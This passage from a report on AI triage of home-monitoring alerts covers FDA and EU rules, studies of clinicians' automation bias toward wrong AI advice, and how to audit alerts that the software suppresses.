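Article 14 does not mention suppressed alerts. A hospital could argue that nobody can reverse a decision to hide an alert without seeing it. A manufacturer might reply that a switch to turn the filter off is enough. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which would help someone investigating a missed patient. However, it does not require the manufacturer to show those records to the nurse on duty.

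US law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets this criterion. Independent review is a condition of the exemption, so not every monitoring device has to allow it.

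The FDA recommends that companies meet the condition by stating whom the software is for and what data it needs, and by describing in plain language how it works and how they tested it. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted data. The agency warns against information overload and advises putting the most important facts first. An alert history that listed every search an agent had made would probably go against this advice.

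Many triage systems would not qualify for the exemption even if they explained their recommendations well. The FDA considers that professionals have too little time to independently review a recommendation in a critical, time-sensitive task. Another criterion excludes software that analyses a "pattern", which the agency takes to mean repeated measurements from a sensor, such as continuous glucose readings but not a single blood pressure result. The FDA describes a continuum between these two examples, and a home cuff used four times a day falls somewhere along it.

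Kim and colleagues write that Sentinel's design aligns with this guidance, citing its detailed reasoning and human oversight. But Sentinel analyses series of home readings and marks some as emergencies that need a response within an hour. Under the FDA's interpretation, that urgency alone would probably make Sentinel a medical device, even if it explains its reasoning well. This classification would not prevent its use.

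The FDA's concern about time also applies to less urgent work. In the earlier example of a clinic with 1,000 readings a day, Sentinel would send about 180 alerts. If a nurse spent two minutes checking each explanation against the patient's record, the reviews would take six hours a day, not including calls to patients.

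## Whether clinicians catch the triage system's mistakes

A nurse can override a wrong rating only after noticing the mistake, and automation bias makes noticing it less likely. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

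Suppose the software rates an oxygen level of 89% as low priority in a patient who left hospital two days ago. A nurse may open the alert, see the rating and close it without reading the chart. Or the nurse may spend the whole shift on higher-priority alerts and never open this one. That can happen without any bias, since even a nurse who distrusts the software can run out of time. Training might change how nurses treat a rating, but they will reach the bottom of the queue only if they have more time or fewer alerts.

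Together, these failures limit how many mistakes nurses can correct by overriding the system. Sentinel rated 12 of 104 actionable readings too low. If nurses opened 60% of such readings in time and recognised half of the mistakes they saw, they would correct about 4 of the 12, or none if they never reached the bottom of the queue.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In the experiment closest to home monitoring, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with highlighted vital signs, or with both. Morey, Rayo and Woods report the experiment in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025) and also describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in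 High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages appear to describe changes in the gap between participants' concern for emergencies and for other patients. If they rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients without AI, a 100% fall would close that gap, and a 120% fall would reverse it, with emergencies rated slightly lower. The 96% to 120% declines apply only to the most misleading predictions, and nearly all the participants were students.

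Nurses also accepted many wrong recommendations in a pilot study. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short invented cases each. Every case came with a recommendation written by a language model, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, although they learned after each case whether the advice had been correct and gained or lost points. They accepted about 84% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But the study had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the participants would have made alone. The researchers recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify their credentials.

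Physicians trained in AI may still miss its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating a language model's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores on only three, the loss on those three was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

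The control group in that trial received correct advice, so the 14 points combine the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. Separating the two requires knowing how clinicians perform without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured this in 259 American clinicians who chose treatments for hospital patients struggling to breathe. Each treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For conditions that the AI got wrong, 62% of treatment decisions were correct without AI and 50% were correct when clinicians saw the wrong prediction. Tiredness could explain part of the fall, since the AI cases always came last.

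### Smaller effects

Some experiments found that experts rarely abandoned a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice moved a correct estimate to the wrong side of a 25% cutoff. In another 29, correct advice moved a wrong estimate to the correct side. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the share among cases with wrong advice must have been higher than 7%. Time pressure left the overall rate at about 7% but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

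Experience may help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested physicians and medical students on diagnosing ear infections. Its measure of automation bias, where a value above 1 means that the AI misleads people, was 1.4 among students and 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of clinical work. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, who rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

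Differences in participants and tasks may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no automation bias, all of which gave experts tasks that matched their work. Three similar studies found much weaker bias than studies of people with no stake in the task, many of whom were online workers paid to finish quickly. Nurses who know their patients may therefore do better than the participants in some experiments.

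### How a queue differs from a written case

Most randomised studies of language models as diagnostic aids have used static written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Diagnosing a written case and scanning a monitoring queue both require someone to compare the software's output with a patient's record, but the resemblance is otherwise limited. Participants in an experiment receive one case at a time, with the relevant facts supplied, and usually must name a disease. A nurse monitoring a queue must decide how soon a patient needs attention, often with old or missing information, but can also telephone the patient.

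Wrong advice was also far more common in the experiments, affecting about half of the cases in the Pakistani trial and in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. In the earlier example of a clinic with 1,000 readings a day, Sentinel would rate about 820 of them low, and 6 of those (one in 137) would need action. A nurse who had opened 100 low-rated readings and found nothing would have good reason to check the next one less carefully. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often nurses would miss an error in ordinary use.

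Checking also takes longer than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A nurse can accept a low rating with one click but may need several minutes to check it against the chart. A triage screen should therefore at least show the patient's usual readings and recent hospital stays beside the rating.

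None of these experiments tested whether clinicians would open a low-rated alert, because the researchers showed them every case. The closest evidence comes from studies of older software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which the software's incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers they had identified without it. Those readers could still see the whole image, whereas a nurse who never opens an alert cannot notice the mistake.

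A shorter queue could instead improve nurses' attention. Reddy and colleagues ask whether clinicians would classify heart recordings more accurately if an AI removed most of the false ones, and call for a prospective study. A clinic could run a small version itself by adding invented patients with ratings that are too low to the queue and recording how many the staff opened and corrected. It would need to tell staff about such tests in advance.

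### Explanations, warnings and judging first

Evidence is mixed on whether a written explanation helps a nurse spot faulty reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI.

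The step-by-step reasoning did not seem to help radiologists reject wrong answers. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain format. With the list, they gave its top diagnosis in 80%. Each format had only a few such cases. The AI was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than in the plain format (75%), which could explain part of the benefit. In cases where the AI's accuracy was the same in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. In the nursing experiment, Morey and colleagues likewise found that adding highlighted vital signs to the predictions made no significant difference.

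Software can also withhold a rating that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned about half of their clinicians to a version that did this and showed "the model defers to you" instead. The table gives results for conditions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or, in a few cases, was right but withheld.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments not given |
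|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the prediction eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Some may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't indicate either way. The share of needed treatments not given rose by 13 percentage points over the no-AI level among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference reliably. A home-monitoring clinic could reduce the risk by moving unrated readings to the top of the queue, so that nobody assumes they are harmless.

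Warning physicians about particular answers helped in another randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

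The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. Other models may detect a planted error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves. For example, if a patient's record omits a recent hospital stay, all the models could fail to account for it and produce a falsely reassuring green light.

Asking clinicians to judge a case before they see the AI's answer might protect them from anchoring on it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared this order with the reverse in 70 American physicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, so the trial measured general performance rather than resistance to errors. Participants also pasted their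 own answers into the same conversation with the AI, so its supposedly independent opinion may have drawn on them.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested misleading advice and found that people who made their own judgment first were less likely to follow it, but the participants were trainee teachers. The researchers note that people who commit to an answer first may also reject good advice. If nurses rated every reading before seeing the software's rating, they would use up much of the time that triage is meant to save. They could instead do this for a small random share of readings, which would also show how often they and the software disagree.

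### Auditing suppressed alerts

The upper limit from a random audit of suppressed alerts, like the one described earlier, is based on the chance of finding no true events, meaning alerts that needed action. Let *p* be the share of suppressed alerts that were true events. Each randomly chosen alert has a 1 − *p* chance of not being a true event, so the chance of finding none in *n* alerts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. For large samples, it is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

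For the earlier example, in which 300 suppressed alerts were checked and none was a true event, that gives an upper limit of 1%. If the rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no true events only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). But 1% of 10,000 suppressed alerts is 100 missed events. To be equally confident that the software had missed no more than ten, staff would have to check about 2,600 of the 10,000 and find none, which would take 87 hours at two minutes each. If they found one true event among the first 300, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%, or roughly 160 events.

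An audit is more practical when the filter hides fewer alerts. AccuRhythm hid 1,007 in the four Scottish hospitals. If experts had checked 300 of these at random and found no true events, they could have been 95% confident that the filter had hidden no more than eight true events. Those checks would have taken about ten hours, while the researchers estimated that the filter saved 185 to 218 hours a year.

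To measure a triage filter's sensitivity, the share of true events it passes to clinicians, a clinic needs to count the true events among both the suppressed alerts and the alerts that clinicians received. Suppose a filter suppresses 10,000 alerts, 100 of them true events. If it also passes 900 true events to clinicians, its sensitivity is 90%. If it passes only 100, its sensitivity is 50%. An audit of only the suppressed alerts would find the same 1% miss rate in both cases.

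When true events are rare, a filter that hides all of them can still pass the audit. Suppose 50 of 10,000 alerts need action and the software hides all 10,000. Its sensitivity is zero, but only 0.5% of the hidden alerts are true events, and a random sample of 300 hidden alerts would contain no true events about 22% of the time.

The shortcut also assumes that the alerts are independent and that the reviewer recognises every true event. Three hundred alerts from 20 patients provide less information than 300 alerts from 300 patients, so if a few patients generate many of a clinic's alerts, the clinic should limit how many it samples from each. If a reviewer recognises only 80% of true events, the upper limit after finding none in 300 alerts rises from 1% to 1.25%. Clinicians often disagree about urgency, as the Sentinel test showed, so two people should review at least some of the sample. The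 sample should mix suppressed alerts with ones the software passed on, so that reviewers don't know what it decided.

### The review at Octagos Health

Octagos Health, which sorts heart-monitor transmissions for clinics, has an independent electrophysiologist (a doctor who specialises in heart rhythms) check the accuracy of its decisions. According to Katapadi and colleagues, the doctor reviews up to 15% of all transmissions, chosen at random.

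The company processed 467,746 transmissions during the 21-month study, so reviewing a full 15% would mean about 70,000, or roughly 160 every working day. That is a heavy load for one doctor, and the actual share may have been much lower. If the doctor had reviewed even 7,000 dismissed transmissions and found no errors, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 0.04%. But the paper does not report how many transmissions the doctor reviewed or how often the doctor disagreed with Octagos.

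The review probably doesn't cover the episodes that Medtronic's AccuRhythm filter hides either, because the electrophysiologist samples only transmissions that reach Octagos. A review that found no errors would therefore support Octagos's decisions but wouldn't show whether AccuRhythm had hidden true episodes.

The SmartECG study reported that the software rejected 2.1% of true arrhythmias. Reviewing a random sample of the software's rejections would instead give an estimate of how many of them were true arrhythmias.

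### What to track after launch

Few developers of hospital warning systems appear to publish how accurate their software is in use. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* cites a review of 14 deployed systems. Twelve had retrospective analyses, but only one had published accuracy results from after its introduction. Home-monitoring programmes have published some data on how clinicians respond, such as the 3.2 days that clinicians in Philadelphia took to act and the 94% of alerts that nurses answered in ACCOMPLISH, but neither figure comes from a test of AI triage.

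Staff can find missed patients by checking what the software did in the days before each unplanned admission or death. Suppose they review 40 admissions and find that the software flagged 22 patients in time, rated 6 too low and hid the alerts of 4, while the other 8 sent no abnormal readings. The software caught 22 of the 32 patients it could have caught, or 69%. The review should also record whether staff responded in time to the 22 flagged patients, since a late response calls for a different remedy from a wrong rating. Random audits are still necessary because some missed patients never go to hospital.

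Published miss rates depend heavily on how a miss is defined. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reported undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%, but the study with the lowest rate may have used a stricter definition that counted only potentially harmful errors. A clinic should therefore decide what counts as a miss before launch.

Clinics should measure response time from when the patient takes the reading, not from when a nurse opens the alert. If nurses answer nine alerts in ten within an hour but leave the tenth for three days, the median won't show the delay. Clinics should therefore report the slowest responses and the share of alerts rated low priority that nobody has opened by their deadline. *NAIL-G*, a proposed framework for nurses' use of AI, suggests also tracking how many recommendations staff independently verify and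 how long it takes to correct a reported hazard.

An overall error rate can hide a problem in one group of patients. If an audit of 300 suppressed alerts finds no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, but if only 30 of those alerts come from patients with darker skin, the limit for that group is about 10%. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* also notes that oxygen sensors tend to overestimate oxygen levels in these patients. If a patient's true level is 88% and the sensor shows 92%, an alert threshold of 90% produces no alert, so an audit of suppressed alerts would miss the case. Finding it requires a blood test or a review of what later happened to the patient. The same article cites an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than White patients with identical readings, so clinics should also compare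 response times by group.

An audit done before a software or device update is weak evidence of how the system will perform afterwards. Before installing a new software version, a clinic can run it on stored readings with known outcomes and examine every case the two versions rate differently. After any update, it should restart the random sample and track the number of alerts per patient. If a new cuff reads 5 mmHg lower than the old one, high blood pressure alerts will fall even if no patient has improved.
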